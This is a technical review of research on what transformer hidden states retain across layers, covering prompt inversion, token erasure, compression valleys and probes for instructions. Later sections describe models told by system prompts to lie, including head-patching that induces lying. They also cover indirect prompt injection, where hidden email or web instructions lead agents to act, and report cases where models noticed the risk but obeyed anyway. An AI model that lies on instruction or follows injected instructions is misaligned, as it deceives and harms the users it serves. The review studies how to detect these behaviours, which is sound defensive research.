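Some methods do much better with a single vector. Dong and colleagues compare their attack with an earlier method by John Morris and colleagues, which reconstructs a prompt from the model's probabilities for the next token. It recovered 25% of the short instructions exactly, with an F1 score of 75, even though those probabilities are computed from the last state and so contain no more information than it does. Badger attributes such results to short and fairly uniform prompts. A trained decoder needs less information from the state when the inputs are more predictable. In his tests, a decoder using the states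 of BERT, an older model, recovered 27% of tokens from 64-token mathematical texts but only 12% from general web text.

Bell's main experiments instead measure how much noise it takes to hide a prompt. An attacker receives a noisy last-token state and has to pick the right prompt from a list of 50,000 candidates. Bell tried 1,536 combinations of model, layer, noise shape and noise strength. Whenever the noise was strong enough that the best attacker succeeded at most half the time, it also changed the model's top prediction more than half the time.

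The last states of these prompts therefore differ by more than the tiny amounts the theorem would allow. But picking one prompt out of 50,000 takes at most 15.6 bits, about as many as specifying a single GPT-2 token. A state could retain those bits under noise even if the rest of the information in a 32-token prompt were much easier to destroy. The noise experiments show that the last state reliably distinguishes a prompt from the others tested, not that the full text can be recovered from a noisy state.

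### Does a failed probe ever mean missing information?

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude from their theorem that "if probes or inversion methods fail, it is not because the information is missing". In exact arithmetic, this is right for any property of the text that precedes the state. If the last-token state determines the prompt, it also determines whether the system prompt asked for false answers, so a probe that fails to detect this has missed information that is present. The searches on GPT-2 are a practical example, since widening the search turned most failures into successes without changing the states.

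The claim is too strong for models as they run in practice, because limited precision forces some long prompts to share the same last-token state. A detail that changes the state by less than the rounding error is lost. No experiment has recovered a long prompt from a single last-token state.

Even where the claim holds, it concerns only the text of the prompt, not what the model has computed from it. A network with random weights satisfies the theorem. Its last state identifies the question "Is Tokyo in Japan?", so a decoder that could recover the question and had access to geographical facts could answer it. In this sense the state carries full information about the answer, although the network has learned nothing about Tokyo. If a probe for truth fails on a trained model, the theorem guarantees only that the state still identifies the question. The model may never have computed the answer,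 or it may hold the answer in a form that the probe cannot read, and injectivity is compatible with both.

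## How single-token representations change with depth

Even if every hidden state still identifies the text that led to it, a simple decoder may recover a given fact easily at layer 2 and hardly at all at layer 15. Researchers have tracked this change most closely for the simplest fact about a position, the identity of its token. The embedding encodes that identity directly. In a left-to-right model, however, the last-layer state at that position is used to predict the next token, so the current token matters there only as far as it helps the prediction.

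### One architecture, three training tasks

Voita and colleagues examined how the training task shapes this process by training the same six-layer transformer on three tasks, with the same text and starting weights. One model predicted the next token from the tokens before it. Another filled in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. The third encoded English sentences for a decoder network, which translated them into German or French.

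Each layer had 512 neurons, too many for the bins that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used. The researchers instead collected the states for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and grouped each layer's states into 10,000 clusters of similar vectors. They then replaced each state with its cluster number and calculated the mutual information between that number and the input token. The cluster number is enough to tell "is" from "was", for example, only if the states for the two words fall into different clusters.

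| Training task | What the top-layer state has to support | Measured information about the input token |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | A prediction of the following token | Falls from bottom to top |
| Hidden token | A prediction of the token at the same position | Falls, then rises in the top two layers |
| Translation | The decoder's choice of words in another language | Falls much less |

They linked these patterns to the bottleneck objective. In both language models, information about the output token grew as information about the input token shrank. They also cited an earlier finding by Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman that untrained recurrent networks preserved word identity better than trained ones.

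In the left-to-right model, states with the same preceding token or a similar position in the sentence also became less likely to lie close together in the upper layers. Information about the grammatical structure to the left of a word first increased and then declined, while information about what would follow the word built up.

All these measurements depend on distances between states. To check the clusters, the researchers mixed 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 words with 9,000 occurrences of similar words, then counted how many of a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. The resulting curves closely resembled the first ones, but this check has the same limitation as the clusters. If a token's identity takes up only a small part of the vector, it hardly affects which states are neighbours, although a linear probe could still recover it. The decline therefore shows that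 token identity has less influence on how the states are arranged, and the true mutual information may be higher than the estimate at every layer.

### Why token identity can come back

The rise in the top layers of the masked model does not violate the data processing inequality, which applies to all the positions in a layer together, not to each one separately. Suppose a sentence reads "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", and by layer 4 the state at the last position no longer identifies "Tokyo". Attention may have copied the word to other positions at an earlier layer, and the phrase "capital of Japan" also makes it easy to guess. Attention at layer 5 can restore the word from either source.

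Voita and colleagues' estimate could also rise without any information from other positions, because the next layer receives the exact state, not the cluster number. Two words may share a cluster at layer 4 while their states differ slightly, and layer 5 may enlarge that difference until the words fall into separate clusters.

In a left-to-right model, other positions can contribute much less. The positions before $i$ have no access to token $x_i$, so they can supply at most a guess based on the context. Once we fix the preceding tokens $x_{<i}$, all the earlier states are fixed too, and the state at position $i$ depends only on its own previous value. The data processing inequality then holds for the single position:

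$$I(x_i;h_\ell^i\mid x_{<i}) \le I(x_i;h_{\ell-1}^i\mid x_{<i}).$$

So the information a state carries about its own token, beyond what the context already predicts, can only decrease with depth. If a probe on such a model reads the token better at layer 25 than at layer 15, the state may have gained context that makes the token easier to guess, or layer 15 may have held the token's identity in a form the probe could not read.

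### Token identity in current models

Current left-to-right models show such a recovery. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes for token identity at each layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models that turn text into vectors for search. Each probe maps a state to a new vector and chooses the token whose embedding is closest to that vector in direction. The probes were very accurate in the earliest layers and least accurate around the middle of the network. Accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the end.

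The steady decline reported in 2019 therefore does not hold for all left-to-right models, at least when measured with a linear probe. The new experiment does not distinguish between the two possible reasons for the recovery. If context explains only part of the recovery, the middle layers must have held some token information that the probe missed.

In the middle layers, the states become harder to read for both wording and meaning. Rizwan and colleagues tested whether these layers give up a token's identity in exchange for its meaning. They used sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but means something else. A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Failures were most common in the same middle layers where token identity was hardest to read. Scores on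 several kinds of task that use the states as summaries of a text also dipped there.

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable view of the middle layers. They gave Qwen3-8B short sequences that follow abstract patterns, such as ABBA for both "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a linear probe to recognise the patterns in one set of words and tested it on another. It did best in the middle layers, where a separate probe for token identity did worse.

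However, both probes read the update that each layer adds, $h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell$, not the state. An update can encode a pattern without repeating the token, while the token's identity remains in the running sum from earlier layers. The result is good evidence of what the middle layers compute, but weak evidence of what the state has lost.

### Words that span several tokens

A token is often a fragment of a word. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has much to do with its meaning. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) investigated what happens to these fragments. They trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the current token, each of the three before it, and the next one.

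On the last token of names such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers. The last tokens of ordinary words in Wikipedia articles showed the same drop, which the researchers call token erasure. The decline was weaker for the first and middle tokens of a name, and much more gradual for most other tokens. When a name was a single token, the probes could identify the token before it almost perfectly. The early drop thus depends on whether the tokens belong to one unit, and the researchers interpret it as a sign that the model combines them.

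They also turned the drop into a score for finding such units, but token erasure, though clear on average, was a poor guide to individual words. The score for a sequence adds up the drops in the probes' probability for the tokens inside it between layers 1 and 9, and subtracts the drops for tokens just outside it. On 500 Wikipedia articles, this produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b. Complete words or names made up 44.9% of them, but these were less than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama-3-8b, only about 5% of the sequences were words or names.

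"Erasure" is also too strong a word for what the probes measured. If a state represents *Star Wars* as a unit, it determines which two tokens came before, but a probe can identify "Star" only if it has learned that association. The researchers note that most of the test sequences never occurred in the probes' training text, to show that the probes had no more practice with ordinary sequences than with names. This also means that the probes had little chance to learn how a particular unit relates to its parts. Exact search does not need to learn such associations, and Nikolaou and colleagues used it to recover every token of short prompts from the states of Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of the models in this study.

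Conversely, word tokens that were absent from the input can become readable in the hidden states. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) describes models that received text split into single characters instead of the usual word tokens. The researchers looked for those word tokens among each hidden state's top-ranked candidates. At the best layer, they found between 51.1% and 96.8% of them, depending on the model and the dataset. The models had combined the characters into units learned in training. Together with the erasure results, this suggests that readable traces of the fragments fade as the model builds a representation of the whole word.

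### Low entropy in the middle layers

A different kind of measurement takes the states of a whole prompt together. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the states of all its tokens at one layer. The largest squared singular value of $X$, written $\sigma_1^2$, is the sum of the rows' squared projections onto the single direction for which that sum is largest. The next, $\sigma_2^2$, is the largest such sum for a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. Together they add up to the total squared length of the rows, $\lVert X\rVert_F^2$. The matrix-based entropy measures how evenly that total is spread over the directions:

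$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}.$$

Two perpendicular vectors of equal length each account for half of the total, so their entropy is 1 bit. Two parallel vectors share one direction, so their entropy is 0. With $r$ non-zero singular values, the maximum entropy is $\log_2 r$. The formula is Shannon's, but the $p_j$ are shares of squared length, not probabilities of different prompts, so $H(X)$ is not the mutual information between the prompt and its hidden states.

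Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, computed this entropy through the layers of several models. In Pythia-410M, a left-to-right transformer, it fell steeply in the middle layers and then rose again, a pattern now called a compression valley. In BERT, which fills in masked words, it stayed high throughout. Mamba, a language model that replaces attention with a recurrent memory, had a flatter curve. The valley was deeper in larger Pythia models and deepened during training. It also appears in newer models, as *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the entropy is high at the first layer, drops sharply, and then climbs to a peak around layer 27. Qwen3-4B-Instruct follows a similar course and peaks at layer 28.

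Skean and colleagues interpreted the valley as an information bottleneck and proposed that left-to-right training leads a model to filter out non-local details in its middle layers. To support this, they used each layer's states as summaries of texts and tested them on 32 tasks such as classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average gains of 2% to 16%. They also found a valley in an image model that predicts patches of a picture in sequence, but not in four image models trained on other tasks.

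If this account were right, the filter would remove non-local details like an instruction in a system prompt hundreds of tokens before the answer.

### One very long vector

Eight months later, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) offered a simpler explanation of the valley. (Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, who had proposed the compression phase with Tishby in 2017, is an author of both studies.) In many language models, a few entries of the first token's state become enormous after the early layers. These entries are called massive activations. In six models with up to 8 billion parameters, the length of the first token's state jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and the entropy fell at the same layers. Layer-to-layer changes in length and entropy had an average correlation of −0.9.

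The researchers proved that a single very long vector must lower the entropy. Let $M=\lVert x_0\rVert^2$ be the squared length of the first token's state, and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let $\theta_i$ be the angle between $x_0$ and $x_i$, and define the alignment

$$\alpha = \frac1R\sum_{i\ne 0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i .$$

This is 0 if all the other states are perpendicular to the first and 1 if they are all parallel to it. The theorem states that

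$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M+\alpha R .$$

The bound follows from projecting every row onto the direction of $x_0$. The first row contributes $M$ to the sum of squared projections, and the other rows together contribute $\alpha R$. Since $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest such sum over all directions, it is at least $M + \alpha R$.

With $c=M/R$, the largest direction therefore has a share of at least $p=(c+\alpha)/(c+1)$. The entropy is highest when the rest is spread evenly over the other $r-1$ directions, which gives the bound

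$$H(X) \le -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)+(1-p)\log_2(r-1).$$

As the first vector grows, $p$ approaches 1 and the bound approaches 0, whatever the other vectors are. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the bound and the measured entropy are almost equal.

### A hundred untouched tokens

Take a prompt with a first token of length 100, followed by 100 tokens of length 1, with all 101 vectors at right angles to one another. Then $M=10{,}000$, $R=100$, $\alpha=0$ and $c=100$, so the first direction has a share of

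$$p=\frac{100}{101}\approx 0.990.$$

The three terms of the bound are 0.014, 0.066 and 0.066 bits, which add up to about 0.146 bits. The maximum for 101 vectors is $\log_2 101\approx 6.66$ bits. In this example the bound is exact, because the remaining length is spread evenly over the other 100 directions.

By this measure the prompt has collapsed almost completely, even though the 100 ordinary tokens are unchanged. Without the first row, their entropy is $\log_2 100\approx 6.64$ bits, the maximum for 100 vectors. The model's own components also rescale every position's vector to the same length before using it, which brings the entropy of the 101 vectors back to 6.66 bits. The long vector would cause trouble mainly for a reader who rounds all positions on one common scale, as in von Strauss's 4-bit test.

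The long vector also contains no information about the context, because attention is causal and no tokens come before the first position. If every prompt begins with the same start-of-sequence marker, the state at that position is the same for every prompt.

We therefore can't tell from low or high entropy whether a model has kept earlier context. The entropy would still be 0.146 bits if we replaced the 100 vectors with any others of the same length that are also at right angles to one another and to the first vector, even vectors unrelated to the prompt.

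To test the explanation in a real model, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the update that the first layer's feed-forward step adds to the first token in LLaMA3 8B. The length of the first token's state then stayed within a factor of two of the others, and the entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The paper gives these values in bits, but its plots show normalised entropy, the entropy divided by its maximum. On that scale, the entropy in the worked example is 0.022.

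The intervention shows that the massive activation causes the valley in this model. It does not measure how spread out the other tokens are in the unaltered model, because removing the update also changes the attention patterns of later layers, which changes the other tokens' states. Recomputing the entropy of the unaltered model without its first row would measure this more directly. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations develop in more than one step, and the valley disappeared only when the researchers blocked every step.

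The theorem also accounts for an observation by Skean and colleagues, who measured entropy at several points within each layer and found that it dropped markedly only after a component's output had been added to the residual stream. Once a massive activation has formed, the residual stream carries it from layer to layer, while most later components' outputs do not contain it, so entropy should be low in the stream but not in those outputs. Skean and colleagues interpreted the drop as the residual connection filtering out noise, but filtering is not needed to explain it.

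### Mixing, compression and refinement

The same massive activations accompany attention sinks, in which many middle-layer heads put nearly all their weight on the first token. A head's weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy can't set them all to zero. But it can add almost nothing to the residual stream by putting the weight on the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues blocked the massive activation in LLaMA3 8B, both the sinks and the valley disappeared.

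From these observations they built an account in three phases:

| Phase | Approximate depth | Attention | Lengths of the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix | 0–20% | Spread over many earlier tokens | Similar for all tokens |
| Compress | 20–85% | Mostly on the first token | First token far longer than the rest |
| Refine | 85–100% | Mostly on the same or a nearby token | Other tokens catch up |

The attention measurements support this division. A score for how widely the attention heads spread their weight starts above 0.7 and falls to between 0.3 and 0.4 when the massive activation appears. Near the end of the network, the first token's state goes from more than 1,000 times as long as the other tokens' states to less than 10 times as long, mainly because the others grow. The phase boundaries differ between models, and in some models the mixing phase lasts only one layer. Gemma 7B reaches the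 second phase differently. Its first token's state is long from the start, and the other tokens' states shrink.

If this account is right, much of the copying between positions happens early. When information from an instruction has not reached the last position by the end of the mixing phase, fewer heads are available to copy it there in the middle layers, though it can remain at the instruction's own positions. Some copying can still happen in the middle layers, since the strength of their attention sinks varies with the prompt.

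The evidence is much weaker for the account's other claim, that the middle layers preserve high-level context and discard redundant detail. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues point out that linear classifiers do best on states from 25% to 75% of the way through the network, while next-token predictions read from the states with the logit lens keep improving up to the last layer. This shows that different layers suit different methods of reading information from the states. A middle layer's states can be easier to classify without containing less information, and the logit lens tends to underestimate the information in early layers.

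The studies also disagree about which layers are best. Rizwan and colleagues found that scores on several of the same kinds of task dipped between 40% and 60% of depth, within the range that the other two studies favour, and usually peaked in the last few layers.

### Models without a clear valley

If sinks exist because a head has no other way to add nothing, giving heads another way should make sinks unnecessary. Gated attention does this by multiplying each entry of the heads' output by a number between 0 and 1. The layer computes these numbers from the current state, so it can switch off a head's contribution directly.

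*Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (Su, 2026) compared a gated model with an ordinary transformer of the same size, about 450 million parameters. The average attention weight on the first token was 0.258 in the ordinary transformer and 0.009 in the gated model, which had no clear compression valley. The gated model also predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity of 14.64 against 14.79. Evidently, a left-to-right model can predict well without a valley, which counts against the view that left-to-right training itself requires a bottleneck.

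Su counted how many directions account for 99% of the variance in the states, rather than measuring matrix-based entropy. The count averaged 880 in the gated model and 839 in the ordinary one, so the gated model looked less compressed. By cosine similarity it looked more compressed, because states of different tokens pointed in more similar directions, with an average of 0.63 against 0.54. Whether a layer looks compressed therefore depends on the measure, even for the same two models.

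Giving attention heads an alternative to sinks does not always remove the valley. Heads in OpenAI's open GPT OSS models can also withhold attention from all tokens, yet Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found massive activations and low entropy in these models. They suggest that the models use the first token as a constant offset, which withholding attention cannot supply.

Su's main design adds a second source of token identity to gated attention by giving every attention layer a learned transformation of the original embeddings in addition to its usual input. This lowered the perplexity further, from 14.64 to 14.13, or about 0.05 bits per token. Su argues that the layers no longer have to preserve each token's identity themselves and can specialise in transforming it. The gain shows that later layers benefit from having the original tokens in an accessible form but, as with the other designs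 that keep early states available, it does not show that an ordinary stream loses the tokens' identity.

Token identity can be hardest to read in the middle layers even without a valley in entropy. Rizwan and colleagues found this in one of the search models they tested, a version of Gemma 3 in which every position can attend to the whole text. Its entropy stayed roughly constant with depth.

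## Can instructions and unasked-about context be read at later layers?

A model about to answer a yes-or-no question needs only one bit to choose its next word. If later layers discarded everything else, the state at the last position would reveal little about the rest of the prompt. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What do your logits know?*, using models that read images as well as text.

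They showed Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and LLaVA-7B images, asked whether each image contained a certain object, and requested a one-word reply. They then trained linear probes on the state at the last position before the answer, to test what else about the image could be read from it. Some images came from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects, and others from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs. If the question was whether a CLEVR scene contained a blue cylinder, for example, they trained one probe to predict the cylinder's size and another to predict the number of other objects. For MSCOCO, they trained a probe to predict whether a photograph contained people when the question was about something else.

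The researchers compared the hidden states with two much smaller summaries: the scores that the tuned lens gives to "yes" and "no" at every layer, and the model's final logits (the scores from which it chooses the next token). The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| What the probe reads | Person in the photograph (chance 50%) | Size of the object asked about (chance 50%) | Average error in the number of other objects (baseline 2.00) |
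|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the best layer | 94% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer | 75% | 81% | 1.13 |
| About 500 final logits | 92% | 87% | 0.84 |
| About 70 final logits | 73% | 81% | 1.27 |
| Final logits for "yes" and "no" only | 50% | 56% | 1.78 |

The other two models gave similar results. Their best hidden states revealed a person with 93% and 94% accuracy, and several hundred final logits did so with 90% and 92%.

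The hidden-state figures come from the layer that did best on validation data, which was consistently an intermediate one, though Fedzechkina and colleagues report that the last layer typically did about as well. The logits give more direct evidence about the last layer because the model computes them only from that layer's state. Each logit is a weighted sum of the entries of the normalised final state, so a linear probe on the logits is also a linear probe on that state. If 500 logits reveal a person with 92% accuracy, some linear probe on the final state can do at least as well.

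The last position can get information about the image only through attention, so the models copied details there that the answer did not require. Keeping those details in the last layer's state cannot help the model produce later words either, because later positions cannot read that state. The details may remain simply because no layer removes them from the residual stream.

The question itself may explain part of the result for people, since a photograph that contains a tennis racket usually contains a person too. Such associations should be much weaker in the generated CLEVR scenes. Some CLEVR questions mentioned the object's size, colour or material, but the probes could also read these properties, less accurately, when the question didn't mention them.

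The researchers also blurred or otherwise corrupted some images, which often changed the answer from "yes" to "no". On CLEVR, a probe that predicted the amount of noise from the two logits for "yes" and "no" had a squared error only about 22% below the baseline, although the researchers describe the accuracy as high.

### An instruction to lie

Once a model has used an instruction to compute its answer, its later layers could in principle keep the answer and drop the instruction. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, looked for traces of an instruction to lie, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model true and false statements to judge, using system prompts to instruct it to answer either honestly or falsely. They wrote 156 versions of the instruction to answer falsely.

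At every layer they measured how far the state lay along three directions. Each direction is the difference between the average states of two groups of trials: true versus false statements, honest trials versus lies, and successful lies versus trials in which the model was told to lie but answered truthfully. Each trial therefore traces a three-dimensional path through the layers. The paths started close together and began to separate at around layer 9 of 32.

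A simple classifier used these measurements from all layers to predict whether the model had been honest, had lied, or had failed to lie when told to. It was right 90% of the time on new statements, where chance was 33%, and 77% of the time when the wording of the system prompt was also new.

When the model was told to lie but answered truthfully, the paths of its states stayed close to those of successful lies along the direction that separates honesty from lying. They also stayed close to those of honest trials along the direction that separates successful lies from failed ones. The states therefore hold a trace of the instruction that is separate from the answer.

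The classifier took all layers as input at once, so these accuracy figures do not show how much of that trace a probe could read from the last layer alone. Usama and Chang's probes identified the type of system prompt at every layer, but personas, safety rules and formatting instructions also differ in topic and vocabulary, so this is an easier task than detecting an instruction to lie.

### Wording, topic and planned answers

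If every prompt asking for false answers contains the word "deceptive", a probe could score perfectly by detecting that word, but it would misclassify "Never be deceptive". Testing on new wordings helps only if they are really different. In the design Yang and colleagues describe, the honest prompt always has the same wording and only the prompts for lying vary. Their classifier may therefore have recognised the honest prompt by its exact words, even when the instruction to lie was newly worded.

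They also ran a harder test in which no prompt mentioned lying. The model played roles such as a salesperson on commission, and sometimes deceived the customer. A classifier trained on explicit instructions to lie reached 68% accuracy in these scenes, compared with 82% for one trained on the scenes themselves. So part of what the first classifier learned did not depend on the words of an instruction, but much of it did not transfer.

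A probe can also detect the model's planned answer instead of the instruction. If every test statement is true, a model that follows the instruction to lie always plans to say "False", so a probe can predict the instruction from the answer. Using equal numbers of true and false statements removes this shortcut, as in the XOR table, where the answer alone can't be used to predict the instruction.

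An experimenter can rule out vocabulary as the signal a probe detects by using the same words in both prompts and swapping what they apply to. One prompt might ask for true answers about cities and false answers about animals, and the other for the reverse. For a question about a city, the probe then has to detect which instruction applies. Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals comes close to this design, but the listener's role is visible in the text, so a probe could still be detecting just a word.

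Some information is only a matter of which words appear in the text. In *Probe, Don't Prompt*, Poliakov and Shvai (2026) trained probes to identify the news sources in 2,556 questions, out of 49 possible sources such as TechCrunch. In 95% of cases, the source's name appears in the question word for word. In all four small models they tested, the best probe used one of the first four layers. On questions that had a source to find, a plain text search was about as accurate as the probe (90.8% against 90.6%). The probe did better only on questions where the correct answer was to name no source.

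The early peak does not mean that later layers lost the names. These probes read the average of the states at all positions, including those of the name, and in the largest model their accuracy stayed nearly constant through the network. Probes that read only the last position also did well in an early layer, but their accuracy fell through the middle layers and rose again only at the end.

### Injected instructions

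An AI agent that reads email or web pages for a user may encounter instructions that an attacker has hidden there, for example to send someone a link. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, tested whether a model's states reveal that it has just read such an instruction.

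They ran eight open models, with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as banking and travel planning. They recorded the model's state at the end of the prompt, just before each response began, and used a linear probe to predict from it whether the latest tool result (the email or page the agent had just opened) contained an injected instruction. They trained each probe on eight combinations of task environment, attack wording and system prompt, and tested it on 16 combinations in which all three were new.

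| Model | Best layer | Depth | AUROC at that layer | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 32 | 6% | 0.934 | 13.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 of 64 | 28% | 0.936 | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7 of 24 | 29% | 0.979 | 3.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 38 of 78 | 49% | 0.948 | 0.4% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 20 of 24 | 83% | 0.977 | 15.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53 of 60 | 88% | 0.951 | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 of 36 | 94% | 0.976 | 24.1% |
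| Kimi-K3 | 92 of 93 | 99% | 0.960 | 1.5% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 0.977 for Kimi-K3. The researchers chose the best layer on the same data they used for testing, which makes all these scores slightly optimistic.)

In half of the models, the probe did best in the last fifth of the network, and in Kimi-K3 it did best at the second-to-last layer. So information about an injected instruction can remain easy to read almost to the last layer. But the best layer follows no common pattern, even within one family of models.

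The best layer may be early partly because of how well probes transfer to new combinations of tasks and attacks. For Qwen3.5-9B, probes at the standard position had an average AUROC of 0.98 across layers on the training combinations, but only 0.72 on new ones. So most layers contained information that revealed the injections, but the direction the probe learned often failed with other tasks and attacks.

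Some of the attacks in the test were not entirely new. One of the two attack templates used in training contains the full text of a test template, and another test template shares most of that text. A translation test gives better evidence that the probes do not simply detect particular words. Dong, Liu and colleagues translated the benchmark into Chinese, and a Qwen3-8B probe trained only on English examples still reached an AUROC of 0.94 on the Chinese ones. A probe trained only on Chinese reached 0.95 on English.

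The attack success rates help rule out that the probes were detecting the model's planned action. GLM-5.2 obeyed only 0.4% of the injected instructions, so its probe cannot have been detecting a plan to obey. It could have been detecting a plan to resist, but the probes for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B also worked when those models obeyed. The researchers had another model rewrite the injections until they succeeded, and kept 500 successful attacks on each model. Without retraining, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma-4-31B on these attacks.

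To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers also asked each model to judge 128 short explanations, such as "Prompt-injection risk is present", and checked which judgments best matched the probe's scores and the presence of an attack. That explanation did not rank first for any model, and it ranked 87th for Gemma-4-31B. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was the explanation that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. A probe for injected instructions may therefore detect any instruction in an unusual place, which would cause false alarms when an email contains a legitimate request.

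### Whether the instruction affects the answer

Yang and colleagues used patching to study the instruction to lie. They ran the model with the honest prompt and replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with their average outputs under a lying prompt. Most heads had little or no effect on the answer, but a handful in the middle layers had a large effect. Patching only those heads reproduced most of the change in behaviour, while patching equal numbers of randomly chosen heads changed almost nothing. Averaging over many statements should cancel out the false answer to any particular one, so these heads probably pass on something about the instruction itself.

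The patches also changed the direction that separates true statements from false ones. In the early layers this direction is nearly the same under both prompts, but by the late layers it points almost the opposite way when the model lies. Patching more of the influential heads increased both this reversal and the shift towards false answers. The researchers conclude only that the two have a common cause, because the experiment did not change one without the other.

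A probe can detect an injected instruction even when the model's reasoning or actions do not reflect the risk. Dong, Liu and colleagues examined 634 turns from difficult attacks on Qwen3-8B in which their probe had correctly detected an injection. They used GPT-5.4 to classify the model's written reasoning and its next action. In 31% of the turns, the reasoning did not mention any risk. In another 47%, the reasoning identified the risk, but the model did not act on it. Only the remaining 22% had both an explicit defensive judgment and a safe action.

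Using the probe to trigger a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning reduced attack success on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9% in the hardest settings. The probe is therefore useful as an alarm, but the inserted warning changed the behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the model itself had begun to use the information the probe detected.

A more direct test of late layers is to move a whole state from one run to another. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks. They stored the states behind each generated token at three late layers, for example layers 27, 29 and 31 of LLaMA's 32. They then asked for only the answer to the same question, and replaced the last state of that prompt with one of the stored states. This produced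 the correct answer for 17% of the stored states in LLaMA and 28% in Qwen.

For each question they averaged the states that had worked and subtracted half the average of those that had not. They then turned the last state of the answer-only prompt to point in the resulting direction, without changing its length.

| State at the end of the answer-only prompt | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
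| Unchanged | 46% | 52% |
| Turned towards the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Turned towards the average of the states that failed | 9% | 16% |
| Turned towards the average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |
| *Step-by-step reasoning, for comparison* | 69% | 77% |

The information in these late states is therefore specific to the question, and the few remaining layers can use it. On arithmetic tasks, the models wrote out short calculations although the prompt still included an instruction not to show any steps. In those cases, changing one late state affected the output more than that instruction did, even though the instruction remained intact at earlier positions.

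However, the 85% does not measure what the model knew, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide which states had worked. On a true-or-false question, a late state that makes the model say "True" counts as a success whenever the statement is true, even if the state contains no reasoning. This is less of a problem for the GSM8K word problems, where the model is unlikely to produce the right number by chance. There, the new direction raised LLaMA's accuracy from 9% when it answered directly to about the level of step-by-step reasoning, 85%. But those states came from a run that had already written out the calculation, so they may contain results that the answer-only run would never have computed. The experiment also covered only late layers, so it cannot show whether earlier states would transfer as well.

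### Depth and distance

An instruction can lose influence as a conversation grows longer, even if no layer discards it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French". For each round, they used a test question to check whether the chatbot still followed its prompt. Over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds. It also gradually adopted its partner's instructions.

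Because attention is causal, later tokens cannot change the states at the system prompt's positions, but how much later positions draw from those states can change. In one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, Li and colleagues found that the share of attention on the system prompt stayed nearly constant during each reply but dropped sharply between turns.

A simple calculation shows why some decline is likely. Suppose a prompt has $P$ tokens and $i$ more tokens follow. If attention were spread evenly, the prompt would receive a share of $P/(P+i)$. For a 20-token prompt, this is 10% after 180 further tokens and 1% after 1,980. Real attention is uneven. But if the scores that a head gives to different positions never differ by more than $\Delta$, no position can receive more than $e^{\Delta}$ times an equal share, so the prompt's total is at most

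$$\frac{P\,e^{\Delta}}{P+i}.$$

Later tokens can also absorb information from the prompt and pass it on. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, proved that this relay slows the decline only a little. The theorem compares two prompts followed by the same text. Under mild conditions, the distance between the two last-layer states after $t$ tokens of that text satisfies

$$\delta_L(t) \le C_L\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

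in a model with $L$ layers, where $C_L$ does not depend on $t$ or $P$. The distance therefore tends to zero as the text grows. For real models the bound says nothing at practical lengths, as Xiang acknowledges. In the early layers of a trained 160-million-parameter model, $\Delta$ was typically 17 or 18, which makes $e^{\Delta}$ more than ten million.

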